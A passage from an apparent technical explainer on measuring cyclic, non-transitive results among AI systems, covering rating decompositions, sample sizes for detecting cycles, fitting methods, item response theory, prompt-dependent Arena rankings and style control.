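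In a large pool, though, a single upset can erase the whole ranking. Suppose 100 systems have a strict order, except that the last beats the first 51 per cent of the time. All 100 then lie on one cycle and get the same rating, although 4,949 of the 4,950 pairs agree with the order. Something similar happened in Vadori and Savani's own experiments. In 67 of their 81 samples of players from nine games, one cycle ran through every player, so the transitive part was zero. This was true of every tic-tac-toe sample, yet a single Elo rating per player picked the usual winner in 93 per cent of the tic-tac-toe pairs that weren't tied.

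## What data and fitting methods does the separation need?

Every split described so far starts from a table of known win logits. In practice, an analyst has a limited number of games, and many pairs of systems may never have met. Ratings can still be estimated fairly well, because all of a system's games help estimate its one rating. Matchup effects need much more data, and under some schedules they cannot be estimated however many games are played.

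### Matchup information comes only from loops

Suppose ten chatbots each play a thousand games against the same baseline model and none against each other. The results give ten win logits, and ratings can match all ten exactly. Because the comparisons form no closed loops, there are no curls to measure, and there is no way to tell from the data whether the chatbots form a perfect ranking or beat one another in cycles.

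If N systems have met in E different pairs, and chains of opponents connect them all, the comparisons contain E − N + 1 independent loops. Fitting the ratings takes N − 1 of the E win logits, and only the rest can show whether ratings alone are enough. The baseline design has 11 systems and 10 pairs, so no logits remain for that test. One direct match-up between two of the chatbots creates the first loop, and a full round robin of 55 pairs creates 45. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Ameli and colleagues analysed, 129 systems had met in 3,455 of 8,256 possible pairs, which gives 3,327 loops.

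Loops show that matchup effects exist, but they don't determine how much of a win logit comes from skill and how much from the matchup. If each pair of N systems has its own matchup value, the model has N − 1 more free parameters than there are pairs. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* proves that an analyst must therefore fix N − 1 of the matchup values in advance, and that the pairs with fixed values must link all the systems. The paper sets the matchup value to zero for every pair that includes system 1.

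That choice is convenient, but it makes each system's rating equal to its win logit against system 1. In the earlier three-system example with g = 1, A beats B by 1.4 logits, B beats C by 1.4, and C beats A by 0.2. C ranks first when A is the reference system, A ranks first when B is, and B ranks first when C is. The Hodge rule, which makes each row of the matchup component sum to zero, also fixes N − 1 values but treats all systems alike.

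### Counting parameters

A planar term has 2N coordinates. Centring them on the origin removes two degrees of freedom. Rotating the plane, stretching one axis while shrinking the other to match, and slanting the axes all leave the predictions unchanged, which removes three more. That leaves 2N − 5 free parameters, plus N − 1 for the ratings.

| Systems | Pairs | Ratings | Centred planar term | Left over |
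|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 195 | 4,656 |

The planar term alone fits any table of three systems exactly, and with ratings included, the model fits any table of four. Five systems leave one degree of freedom to test whether one plane is enough, and ten systems leave 21. With ten systems, adding a second plane uses 11 of those 21. These counts assume that every pair has met.

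### How many games one triple needs

If two evenly matched systems play n games, their estimated win logit has a variance of about 4/n. A curl adds three independent logits, so its variance is about 12/n and its standard error is about 3.5/√n.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a curl of size c at the usual 5 per cent level, c must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving 2.8 × √(12/n) = c gives

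n ≈ 94/c² games per pair.

The table applies this to pure cycles, in which each of three systems beats the next at the same rate.

| Win rate around the cycle | Curl | Games per pair | Total if ten systems play a round robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.22 | 64 | 2,900 |
| 55% | 0.60 | 260 | 11,700 |
| 52% | 0.24 | 1,630 | 73,500 |
| 51% | 0.12 | 6,540 | 294,000 |

Near-even matches give the most precise estimates. When one system wins 90 per cent of the time, the variance of the logit after n games is 11/n instead of 4/n, so triples that mix strong and weak systems need more games. Uneven schedules also waste data. If two pairs in a triple have met 1,000 times and the third only 20 times, the curl is no more precise than if each pair had met 58 times.

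Ameli and colleagues' data average 398 votes per compared pair, or about 317 without ties. With 317 votes per pair, the curl in a triple must be about 0.55 to have an 80 per cent chance of detection. A pure cycle has that curl when each chatbot beats the next roughly 55 per cent of the time. Weaker cycles could easily exist among these chatbots without being detected in any one triple.

### Testing many triples at once

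Ten systems form 120 triples and 100 systems form 161,700. If every true curl were zero, testing each triple at the 5 per cent level would still flag about 6 triples for ten systems and 8,000 for 100. The simplest correction, dividing 5 per cent by the number of tests, raises the required number of games per pair from 94/c² to about 229/c² for ten systems and 426/c² for 100.

A single test of the whole table avoids much of this problem. *Distributions of the largest singular values of skew-symmetric random matrices* (Kuriki, 2010) compares two such tests. One adds up the squared matchup residuals over all pairs, scaled by their sampling error. If results are additive, this sum follows a chi-square distribution with (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 degrees of freedom. The other uses only the largest planar term in the residuals, so it has more power when one plane contains most of the matchup structure.

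Kuriki tried both on the 1997 season of Japan's Central League, in which six baseball teams played 27 games per pair. The largest curl came from a cycle in which Chunichi beat Hanshin 17–10, Hanshin beat Yokohama 17–10, and Yokohama beat Chunichi 19–8. Taken alone, that triple has a p-value of about 0.005, but it is the most extreme of 20 triples, and correcting for this raises the value to about 0.09. The chi-square test gave 0.107 and the largest planar term 0.054. A third version, which doesn't assume a known amount of noise, gave 0.035. Even with a full season of 405 games, it was doubtful whether the league had any matchup structure.

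A test for matchup effects anywhere in the table gains power as more systems are added. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, prove that if each of N systems meets every other k times, the smallest typical departure from Bradley–Terry that a test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(Nk). For one triple, it is proportional to 1/√k. With 100 systems and ten games per pair, the chi-square test can detect typical matchup effects of roughly 0.14 logits. Confirming a particular cycle of that strength would take more than 500 games per pair, even without a correction for multiple tests. An analyst can therefore have enough games to detect matchup effects but far too few to identify which systems they involve.

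### Markov chain Monte Carlo

The most informative way to fit the model is to draw many sets of parameter values from the posterior distribution, which combines the random-effects assumptions with the results. Markov chain Monte Carlo does this by updating one group of parameters at a time. Hoff uses such a sampler for network data. For wins and losses, one can combine his treatment of the latent coordinates with a device that Okahara and colleagues use for the logistic curve:

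1. For each pair, draw a random weight ω_ij from a Pólya–Gamma distribution, which depends on n_ij and the current m_ij. Given this weight, the pair's record acts like one normally distributed measurement of m_ij, with value (y_ij − n_ij/2)/ω_ij and variance 1/ω_ij.
2. Draw the ratings from their normal distribution, given everything else.
3. Draw the u's given the v's, and then the v's given the u's. The planar term is a product, but it is linear in either set when the other doesn't change, so both draws are again normal.
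4. Draw the variances of the ratings and the coordinates, which control how strongly the model shrinks each.
5. Repeat thousands of times and discard the early rounds.

Each round gives a complete table of win logits. An analyst can split each table into ratings and matchup effects and compute intervals for both across the rounds, or count how many of the tables contain a cycle.

Okahara and colleagues sample the entire matchup component, which has (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 dimensions, rather than using planes. They use a "horseshoe" prior to shrink the dimensions with little support in the data. They tested the method on simulated tables of ten systems with 20 games per pair, in which matchups made up more than half of the variation. The 95 per cent intervals for the rating part of a win logit averaged 0.85 logits wide and contained the true value 95 per cent of the time. Those for the matchup part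 averaged 1.52 logits wide and contained the true value 92 per cent of the time. Bradley–Terry intervals for the win logits were much narrower, at 0.78 logits, but contained the true value only 36 per cent of the time.

Their two data sets on animal dominance show the effect of sample size. Ten canaries fought 10,693 times, or 238 times per pair on average, and every posterior draw contained a cycle. Nine guanacos had 503 encounters, or 14 per pair, and the posterior probability that they had a consistent ranking was 0.63. The two species may well differ, but 14 encounters per pair could hardly have settled whether the guanacos had a consistent ranking, since a single triple would need a curl of about 2.6 to stand out.

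When fitting the full matchup component, one step of the sampler handles a matrix with a row for each of the component's dimensions, so going from 30 systems to 100 makes that step take about 1,700 times as much computation. If two systems have never met, the data provide almost no information about their matchup effect, and the prior largely determines the estimate. A planar term can estimate these effects better if its form is roughly right, because each system has the same coordinates against every opponent. It also has far fewer parameters, although Hoff's samplers still become cumbersome above a few thousand units.

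### Gradient fitting

A faster method looks for a single best set of values. Let e_ij = y_ij − n_ij σ(m_ij), the number of wins by which i exceeds its prediction against j. The log-likelihood then has these slopes:

- for the rating a_i, Σ_j e_ij;
- for the coordinate u_i, Σ_j e_ij v_j;
- for the coordinate v_i, −Σ_j e_ij u_j.

At each step, the algorithm moves every number slightly along its slope and then recomputes the predictions. The coordinates must start at small random values, because if they all start at zero, their slopes are also zero and the model remains a Bradley–Terry model.

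To keep the model from fitting noise, analysts usually subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood, proportional to the sum of the squared coordinates. This is closely related to the random-effects approach because, as Fang and colleagues point out, the most probable values under a prior are also penalised maximum-likelihood estimates. A single best fit doesn't provide uncertainty intervals, but an analyst can get them by resampling the games and refitting the model many times.

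The weakness of this method is that the log-likelihood can have several peaks as a function of the coordinates. Lee and Chen object that earlier work on the blade-chest model does not guarantee that the algorithm finds the highest peak. Running the algorithm from several random starts and keeping the best result helps in practice but does not provide that guarantee.

### The convex estimator

Lee and Chen avoid the problem by fitting the win logits directly, without coordinates. They maximise the log-likelihood over all skew-symmetric tables whose nuclear norm is at most C × N. The log-likelihood has only one peak as a function of the win logits, and the tables within the limit form a convex set, so any table that the algorithm can no longer improve is a best fit.

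The algorithm starts with a table of zeros and repeats two steps. It first takes a gradient step to increase the log-likelihood. If the resulting table exceeds the limit, the algorithm splits it into planar terms and reduces the size of each by the same amount, just enough to satisfy the limit, setting any size that would become negative to zero. Lee and Chen prove that the table stays skew-symmetric throughout. Averaging each row of the final table gives the additive effects.

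Their main theorem says that, with high probability, the mean squared error of the estimated win probabilities is at most a constant times

C / √(pN),

where p is the lowest comparison rate of any pair. The product pN is roughly the number of opponents each system has met, so quadrupling that number halves the bound. They also prove that no other method can improve on this rate in general.

The theorem assumes that the true table satisfies the limit, that the maximum number of games per pair doesn't grow with the pool, and that all pairs have similar chances of meeting. It also requires p to be at least of order log(N)/N, because below that level the systems tend to split into groups that never meet. At that minimum, growing the pool from 500 systems to 2,000 lowers the bound by only about 10 per cent.

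The second and third assumptions matter less than they may seem to, because Lee and Chen also give versions of the theorem without them, with different rates. The theorem concerns average error over all pairs, which is a more serious limitation for anyone studying cycles, because a table with a small average error can still be wrong about a particular triple. The theorem also does not give a sample size, because its constants are unspecified.

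### Perfect records and arbitrary axes

When one system has won every game against another, the observed win logit for that pair is infinite. Bradley–Terry can usually still give finite ratings because each rating also depends on other games, but a model with a free value for every pair cannot give a finite estimate for that pair. Perfect records are common in sparse data. If ten evenly matched systems play four games per pair, an average of five or six of the 45 pairs will have a perfect record by chance.

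A quick way to keep the estimates finite is to add half a win to each side, which turns a 4–0 record into a logit of log(4.5/0.5) = 2.20. Random effects and penalties also keep them finite, and they use the other results. Lee and Chen's limit does the same, but they still removed players who had never won or never lost, partly to make the comparison with Bradley–Terry fair.

Rotating the plane of latent coordinates does not change any prediction, so a high value of u_i has no fixed meaning such as "good at attacking". Averaging the coordinates over posterior draws is wrong for the same reason. A half-turn flips the sign of every coordinate, so averaging a draw with its half-turned copy puts every system at the origin and erases the planar term, even though both draws give identical predictions. Averaging the win logits first and then extracting the coordinates avoids this.

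### How shrinkage moves matchups into the ratings

Some shrinkage is necessary, but too much makes matchup effects look like skill. The 75 per cent cycle is again an example, with 800 games between A and B and 100 for each of the other pairs. The strength of the cycle, g, has a normal prior centred on zero, while the ratings are left free. The table shows the most probable values for different widths of that prior.

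| Standard deviation of the prior on g | Estimated g | A's lead over B, in Elo points | Predicted win rate of A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.10 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 1.05 | 7 | 26% |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 25 | 30% |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 79 | 43% |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 122 | 53% |
| 0 (Bradley–Terry) | 0 | 152 | 61% |

The first row gives the true values. As the prior tightens, the fit attributes more of A's 600 wins over B to a higher rating for A. On a balanced schedule, the ratings in this example would stay equal however tight the prior was. More data also weaken the prior's effect. With ten times as many games, a prior standard deviation of 0.10 would distort the ratings about as much as one of 0.32 does here.

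A penalty on the squared coordinates can even set the whole planar term to zero. The penalty is in effect proportional to the term's size, so the best fit is zero unless the likelihood improves faster than the penalty grows. An estimate of exactly zero may therefore mean only that the penalty was too strong for the amount of data.

### Choosing the number of planes

Adding a plane never makes the fit to the training data worse, so analysts choose the number of planes by how well the model predicts games left out of training. Lee and Chen choose their limit C this way, using half of the games for training, 20 per cent to compare 20 values of C between 0.1 and 10, and the remaining 30 per cent for a final test. The same procedure works for models with zero, one or two planes.

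If the analyst holds out individual games for testing, most of the test pairs also appear in the training data, so a model can score better by memorizing their records. Holding out all the games between some pairs is a harder test. It shows whether the latent coordinates can predict a matchup that has never taken place, which is the main reason for using them.

Comparing models by held-out likelihood also takes many games. Suppose Bradley–Terry predicts an even match in every test pair, while a richer model correctly predicts 55 per cent for one side. The richer model gains an average of only 0.005 in log-likelihood per game, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. It takes about 1,600 test games for the average gain to reach two standard errors. If a comparison favours zero planes, the matchup effects may be absent or just too small to estimate well from the available data.

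### Ties

Counting a tie as half a win for each side pulls every win logit towards zero. If A beats B in 60 games, loses 20 and ties 20, A's logit is 1.10 without the ties and 0.85 with them. A cycle of three such records therefore has a curl of 3.30 without the ties and 2.54 with them.

Other models give ties their own probability. In the Davidson model, ties are most likely between closely matched systems, but the ratio of wins to losses still depends only on the win logit, so one can add a planar term as before. Ameli and colleagues found that a single tie parameter left errors of more than 10 per cent in the predicted ties. Using a small number of factors to vary the parameter by pair cut those errors by two orders of magnitude. Their tie parameter is the same whichever system is listed first, so it can't favour either system or produce a cycle.

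A tie is probably weak evidence that two chatbots are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ties were 37 per cent more likely on the easiest prompts than on others, while the gap between two models' ratings had little effect. Skipping rating updates after ties improved prediction accuracy by 0.5 to 3 per cent, depending on the rating system. The study tested ratings, not curls, but its results support leaving ties out when estimating matchup effects. Leaving them out widens the standard errors by about 12 per cent when 20 per cent of results are ties, as in Ameli and colleagues' data.

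## What changes when each pair is a prompt and a system?

So far both members of every pair have been systems. When a chatbot answers an exam question, the pair is one system and one prompt, and the table of results has systems as rows and prompts as columns. Such a table is rectangular. It has no diagonal, and no entry repeats another with the roles swapped, so skew-symmetry does not apply and a rank-one term no longer has to be zero. If t_ik is the log-odds that system i answers prompt k correctly, the smallest multiplicative model is

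t_ik = s_i − d_k + u_i v_k,

where s_i is the system's skill and d_k is the prompt's difficulty. The product u_i v_k lets a system do better on some prompts, and worse on others, than its skill suggests.

Suppose A gets 80 per cent of coding questions and 50 per cent of history questions right, and B does the reverse. The log-odds are 1.39 for the 80 per cent entries and 0 for the others. Both systems have the same average log-odds, and so do both subjects, so a model with only skill and difficulty predicts 0.69, or 67 per cent, for every entry. Matchup effects can be added by setting u to 0.83 for A and −0.83 for B, and v to 0.83 for coding and −0.83 for history. The product of u and v then adds 0.69 where a system is strong and subtracts 0.69 where it is weak, which fits all four entries.

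Two systems and two prompts are enough to reveal such a pattern, whereas a table of wins needs at least three systems. The pattern is measured by A's lead over B on coding minus its lead on history, which here is 1.39 − (−1.39) = 2.77. Skill and difficulty fully explain a complete table exactly when this difference is zero for every choice of two systems and two prompts.

### Item response theory

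Psychologists who design exams have long used models of this kind under the name item response theory. The simplest version sets t_ik = θ_i − b_k, where θ_i is the test-taker's ability and b_k is the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with questions as opponents, where a system "beats" a question by answering it correctly. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that this model's main weakness is its assumption that every question separates strong systems from weak ones equally well.

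The two-parameter version drops that assumption by giving each question a discrimination a_k:

t_ik = a_k(θ_i − b_k).

The scale of the discriminations is arbitrary, so let them average 1. The formula then rearranges to

t_ik = θ_i − a_k b_k + θ_i(a_k − 1),

which is skill, minus difficulty, plus a rank-one term with u_i = θ_i and v_k = a_k − 1. Discrimination is therefore a multiplicative effect, but a restricted one, because the system's latent number has to equal its ability. If two systems have abilities of 1 and −1, their gap is 1 logit on a question with discrimination 0.5 and 3 logits on a question with discrimination 1.5. As long as every a_k is positive, the same system is ahead on both. The two-parameter model can't describe A and B above, who swap places between coding and history.

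Multidimensional item response theory can. It gives each system several abilities and each question a weight, or loading, for each ability:

t_ik = a_k1 θ_i1 + … + a_kr θ_ir − b_k.

This is a sum of r rank-one terms minus a difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls abilities compensatory when one can make up for the lack of another, as it can in this sum. An analyst can rotate the ability axes without changing any prediction, as with the planar term, so calling one axis "reasoning" takes an extra assumption.

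Researchers now use all these versions on language models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) fits the two-parameter model and uses its estimates of difficulty and discrimination to choose which questions to ask. The choice matters because the information in an answer grows with the square of the question's discrimination, so one question with a discrimination of 2 can give as much information as four with a discrimination of 1. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) works with loading vectors as well as single abilities. For systems that read images, *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes a version whose abilities have fixed meanings, such as visual, textual and joint visual-textual skill.

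### Systems and tasks in one matrix

Balduzzi and colleagues fit a rectangular table into the skew-symmetric framework by treating systems and tasks as players in a single tournament. They start from a table of scores S_ik with an overall mean of zero. A system's skill s_i is its average score, and a task's difficulty d_k is minus the average score on that task. The combined matrix then has four blocks.

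| | against system j | against task l |
|---|---|---|
| **System i** | s_i − s_j | S_il |
| **Task k** | −S_jk | d_k − d_l |

This matrix is skew-symmetric, and its curl is zero for every triple if and only if every score equals skill minus difficulty. The parts of the scores that skill and difficulty don't explain form a rectangular table of residuals.

The singular value decomposition expresses that table as a sum of rank-one terms λ u_i v_k, with the largest λ first. The u's are the systems' latent abilities, and the v's show how much each task draws on them. Each rank-one term becomes a planar term in the combined matrix. If we absorb λ into the u's and place system i at (u_i, 0) and task k at (0, v_k), the planar formula gives u_i v_k between a system and a task, and zero between two systems or two tasks. So a rank of one in the table corresponds to a rank of two in the combined matrix,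 which agrees with the earlier rule that skew-symmetric matrices have even rank.

The decomposition needs a complete table, and real benchmark tables are mostly empty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible entries. It fitted the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, one capability number per model explained 71 per cent of the variation on average. The residuals may reflect specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests images as well as text. Gemini models tended to show the reverse pattern.

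Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns with principal component analysis, a close relative of the singular value decomposition. Three of the Rosetta Stone paper's five authors work at Epoch AI, a research institute. The largest component covered about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it resembles general skill. The next one favoured tasks in which a model acts as an agent and gave negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. Five Claude models scored highest on it. Its size was only borderline compared with random data, and the analysis filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which can itself create patterns. The evidence for the shared component is stronger. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68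 for benchmarks in different ones.

### Three prompt types that produce a cycle

A vote between two chatbots involves one prompt and two systems, so it compares two entries in the same column of the table. The prompt's difficulty cancels, and i's win logit against j on prompt k is

(s_i − s_j) + (u_i − u_j)v_k.

For any one prompt, the comparison between two systems is a difference between their ratings. Results on each prompt are therefore additive and can't contain a cycle, but results combined over many prompts can contain one.

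Suppose an arena gets three equally common types of prompt, with the following Bradley–Terry scores.

| Prompt type | A | B | C | A's win logit over B | A's win rate over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 88.1% |
| **Average** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 59.3% |

Across all prompts, A beats B 59.3 per cent of the time. The example is symmetrical, so B beats C and C beats A at the same rate. The systems have a clear ranking within each type of prompt, but the overall results form a cycle.

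The logits average to zero, since 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the cycle comes entirely from averaging probabilities. A logit of 2 puts the win rate 38 points above an even match. A logit of −4 is twice as far from zero but puts the win rate only 48 points below even, because a win rate cannot fall much further once it is near zero. A gains 38 points twice and loses 48 once, so its average win rate is 9.3 points above even.

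The strength of the cycle therefore depends heavily on how much the scores differ within each prompt type.

| Scores within each type | Win rate around the cycle |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 50.5% |
| 1, 0, −1 | 52.7% |
| 2, 0, −2 | 59.3% |
| 4, 0, −4 | 65.5% |

As the score differences within each prompt type grow, the winner on each prompt becomes certain and the win rate approaches two thirds. This limit is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, with prompt types in place of voters. When the differences are small, the logistic curve is nearly straight, so averaging probabilities is almost the same as averaging logits. Even with a difference of one logit, or 174 Elo points, between neighbours within each type, detecting the cycle would take nearly 900 votes per pair.

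### What a system-level planar term misses

A planar term fitted to the overall results would match all three win rates exactly by placing the systems 120 degrees apart. But it would predict that A beats B 59.3 per cent of the time on every prompt, when the true figure is 88 per cent on some prompts and 2 per cent on others. Bradley–Terry, which rates all three systems equally, has an average log-loss per vote (minus the log of the probability given to the actual winner) of 0.693. The planar term lowers this to 0.676. Separate ratings for each prompt type lower it to 0.274, a reduction about 25 times as large, and also explain the cycle, which the planar term only describes.

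The planar coordinates also depend on the mix of prompts. If half the prompts are type 2 and a quarter are each of the other two types, B beats A 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 67 per cent and C beats A 67 per cent. The cycle becomes the ranking B, C, A, even though no system performs differently on any prompt. The prompt-level ratings stay the same and predict the new results correctly.

The table of scores in this example has rank two, so it uses two latent abilities, but one can be enough to produce a cycle. Suppose that on a third of prompts X leads Y by 2.3 logits and Y leads Z by 2.3, while on the rest the order reverses and each of these gaps is 0.7. X then beats Y 52.4 per cent of the time, Y beats Z 52.4 per cent, and Z beats X 53.8 per cent. X has the highest average logit but loses most of its votes against Z. This cycle depends on the uneven split, because with one latent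 ability and a symmetrical spread of v's no cycle can occur. The two-parameter model can't produce a cycle under any mix of prompts if its discriminations are all positive, since the abler system is then the favourite on every prompt.

Some cycles are too strong to come from a mix of prompts alone. In a Bradley–Terry model of one prompt, each system in effect draws a random performance, and the better performance wins. For any three draws, at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" can be true. The three probabilities therefore sum to at most 2 on every prompt, and so do their averages across prompts. The 75 per cent cycle from earlier sections sums to 2.25, so no mix of prompts with additive ratings could produce it. An analyst who established such a cycle would have to look for a cause within single prompts, such as a judge who applies different criteria to different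 pairs. A weaker cycle may come from the mix of prompts, from effects within prompts, or from both. One way to tell is to fit ratings that vary by prompt, then check whether adding a planar term still improves predictions on unseen votes.

### Separate rankings for groups of prompts

Most prompts on a public arena get a single vote. One vote can't determine a prompt's latent numbers, so every practical method has to pool votes across prompts.

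The simplest way to let rankings vary with the prompt is to sort votes into groups and fit a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to each. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, using about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Rankings for a single language or language family fitted the votes in that group much better than the global ranking did, and the models' ratings were much further apart. Grok-4, one of the top five overall, ranked last for Afro-Asiatic languages. Rankings for task categories did little better than the global one.

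Part of this contrast probably comes from group size. A group needed only 50 votes to be included, which is far too few to rank 52 models. In small groups some models win or lose every vote, so their fitted ratings diverge to plus or minus infinity and the spread widens. The rankings were also tested on the votes used to fit them, which favours small groups. Random groups of votes did show smaller spreads, so language may well matter, but held-out votes would be a fairer test.

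Moondra and colleagues also report that 72 per cent of decisive votes cancel against an opposite vote on the same pair. This needn't mean that groups of users disagree, because a uniform 64–36 split would cancel just as many. They also report that five rankings together "cover" over 96 per cent of votes, while the global ranking covers 21 per cent. This is unsurprising, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five predicts it well. A ranking with wide gaps between systems and its exact reverse would together cover every decisive vote, even if the votes were random.

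### Sharing information across tasks

Low-rank models reduce the noise in small groups by assuming that a few latent abilities explain performance on all tasks. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, arrange the ratings in a table Θ, with a row for each task and a column for each model, and require it to have low rank. The probability that model m beats model m′ on task t is σ(Θ_tm − Θ_tm′), so each vote measures the difference between two entries in one row. They make each row sum to zero to fix that task's zero point.

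The test fit a rank-three table to 81,150 Arena votes among 30 models in ten task categories. The table has 108 free parameters, compared with 290 for ten separate rankings. It has no separate term for average skill, so overall strength probably takes up much of one of the three dimensions. The algorithm first fits the whole table with a penalty on its nuclear norm, then re-estimates each model's latent numbers while holding the tasks' numbers fixed, and finally does the reverse. Each step uses a different part of the data.

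Li and colleagues tested the method on sparse data by fitting it to random subsets of the votes. The table below gives the average number of wrong models in each task's top five.

| Votes used | Low-rank model | Separate Bradley–Terry rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,623 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 8,115 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 16,230 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 40,575 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

With 8,115 votes, each pair of models has met about twice per task, and sharing information corrects about one place for every three top-five lists. This advantage disappears with half of all the votes. However, the "correct" top fives came from separate Bradley–Terry rankings fitted to all the votes, so the comparison increasingly favours separate rankings as the subset grows. It can't show whether the low-rank table would be closer to the truth.

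The gain is clearer for statements about uncertainty. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Li and colleagues built rank intervals meant to hold for all ten tasks at once. With all the votes, the low-rank model's intervals were enough to settle whether it belonged in the top ten in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 61 per cent for separate rankings. On mathematics alone, however, separate rankings gave the narrower interval with all the votes, 6.1 places against 7.4 for the low-rank model. A companion paper, *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026), extends the table to further dimensions, such as language or user group, and derives intervals for quantities such as a model's average win rate against a reference pool.

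### Ratings predicted from the prompt

A task category is a coarse description of a prompt, and many prompts belong to several. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, make each model's rating a linear function of the prompt's features:

θ_i(x) = β_0i + x'β_i.

In this multiplicative model, the prompt's numbers x are known, and only each AI model's numbers β_i need estimating. The study used ten yes-or-no tags from Arena, such as Code, Math and Creativity, for votes on ten AI models. Grok-4 ranked last on a mixture of tags representing complex coding and first on a mixture representing creative work, and each 95 per cent interval contained only that rank. Qwen-Max ranked second on the coding mixture and ninth on the creative one.

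Most of the estimates were far less certain than those reversals. On prompts tagged only as Code, Qwen-Max ranked first, but its interval ran from first to fourth. On prompts tagged only as Problem Solving, eight of the ten models had intervals that included first place. In a separate analysis of five older models by prompt length, every interval ran from first to fifth for prompts longer than about 1,100 tokens. Each interval also covers only one model, so some of the many in the paper will miss the true rank by chance.

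Someone has to choose the tags, and narrow topics still get too few votes for a stable ranking. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 0.6 per cent of Arena prompts are about the database language SQL and estimates that a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so ranking systems on SQL would take between half a million and a million votes in total. The paper's method trains a language model to read a prompt and produce a Bradley–Terry rating for each of 130 systems. The model's last layer is linear, so each system's rating is a weighted sum of numbers the model computes from the prompt, with weights specific to that system. This structure resembles multidimensional item response theory, except that the model can compute the latent numbers even for a prompt nobody has voted on. There are more of these numbers than there are systems, so the table of ratings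 is not restricted to low rank.

Frick and colleagues trained it on up to 1.5 million votes and tested it on another 41,507. Arena's average ratings predicted these votes somewhat better than a coin flip, and adding the prompt produced a further improvement several times as large. This may be partly because Arena tends to pair systems with similar ratings, so the ratings give little basis for predicting which system will win.

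Frick and colleagues rank systems over a set of prompts by averaging the predicted win rates and fitting one Bradley–Terry model to the averages. They acknowledge that the averaged win rates no longer follow a logistic model. In the three-type example, fitting this single model would give A, B and C equal ratings and hide the cycle, although the predictions for each prompt type still contain it.

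A router can also use the prompt-level ratings to choose which system answers each prompt. In the three-type example, sending type 1 to A, type 2 to B and type 3 to C would win 79 per cent of votes against any one of the three, equivalent to a lead of 228 Elo points. Frick and colleagues tried this on Arena in January 2025 with 34 systems. The best of their four routers scored 1389, 25 points above the strongest single system, which corresponds to winning about 54 per cent of votes against it. They couldn't explain why that router did better than two larger ones and suggested it may have been chance, so 25 points may overstate the gain.

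## Is non-transitive structure a matter of style?

A system may win because its answers are more accurate, or just because they are longer and better formatted. Splitting the model into a rating and a planar term does not separate capability from style. A taste that all judges share affects the ratings, and adding a planar term does not remove that effect. A cycle can also come from real differences in what the systems can do. This matters to anyone who reads the ratings as a measure of capability, but not for a router that only has to send each prompt to the likely winner.

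### A taste that all judges share

Suppose A, B and C give equally good answers, but A's are one standard deviation longer than B's, which are one standard deviation longer than C's. Every judge adds 0.25 logits for each standard deviation of extra length. A's win logit is then 0.25 against B and 0.50 against C, and B's is 0.25 against C. The curl is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.50 = 0, so the results are additive. Bradley–Terry puts neighbouring systems 43 Elo points apart, and adding a planar term changes nothing because the matchup component is zero.

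A model that can represent cycles can therefore still favor longer answers. Huang and colleagues noticed that training chatbots with the General Preference Model, which consists entirely of planar terms, tends to make their answers longer. Adding judges doesn't help either if they all share the same preference. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of language models used as judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

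### Style control

The usual remedy is to measure style and include it in the regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this method, called style control, to Chatbot Arena, which began as a project of the LMSYS research group. In a single battle between i and j, the win logit becomes

m_ij = r_i − r_j + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + γ_3 z_3 + γ_4 z_4.

The four z's compare the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. Each z is the ratio (f_i − f_j)/(f_i + f_j), standardised over all battles, where f_i and f_j are the counts for the two answers. The ratio gives 20 extra tokens more weight when the answers are short. For example, the ratio is 0.02 for 520 tokens against 500, but 0.33 for 40 against 20.

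The regression can separate length from skill only because a system's answers vary in length from battle to battle. If each system always wrote answers of the same length, and z were simply the difference between the two systems' lengths, one could raise γ and lower the ratings of the longer-winded systems to match without changing any prediction.

LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, or 43 Elo points per standard deviation. The other three coefficients were between 0.019 and 0.031. Some ranks changed substantially, as these examples show (tied systems share a rank).

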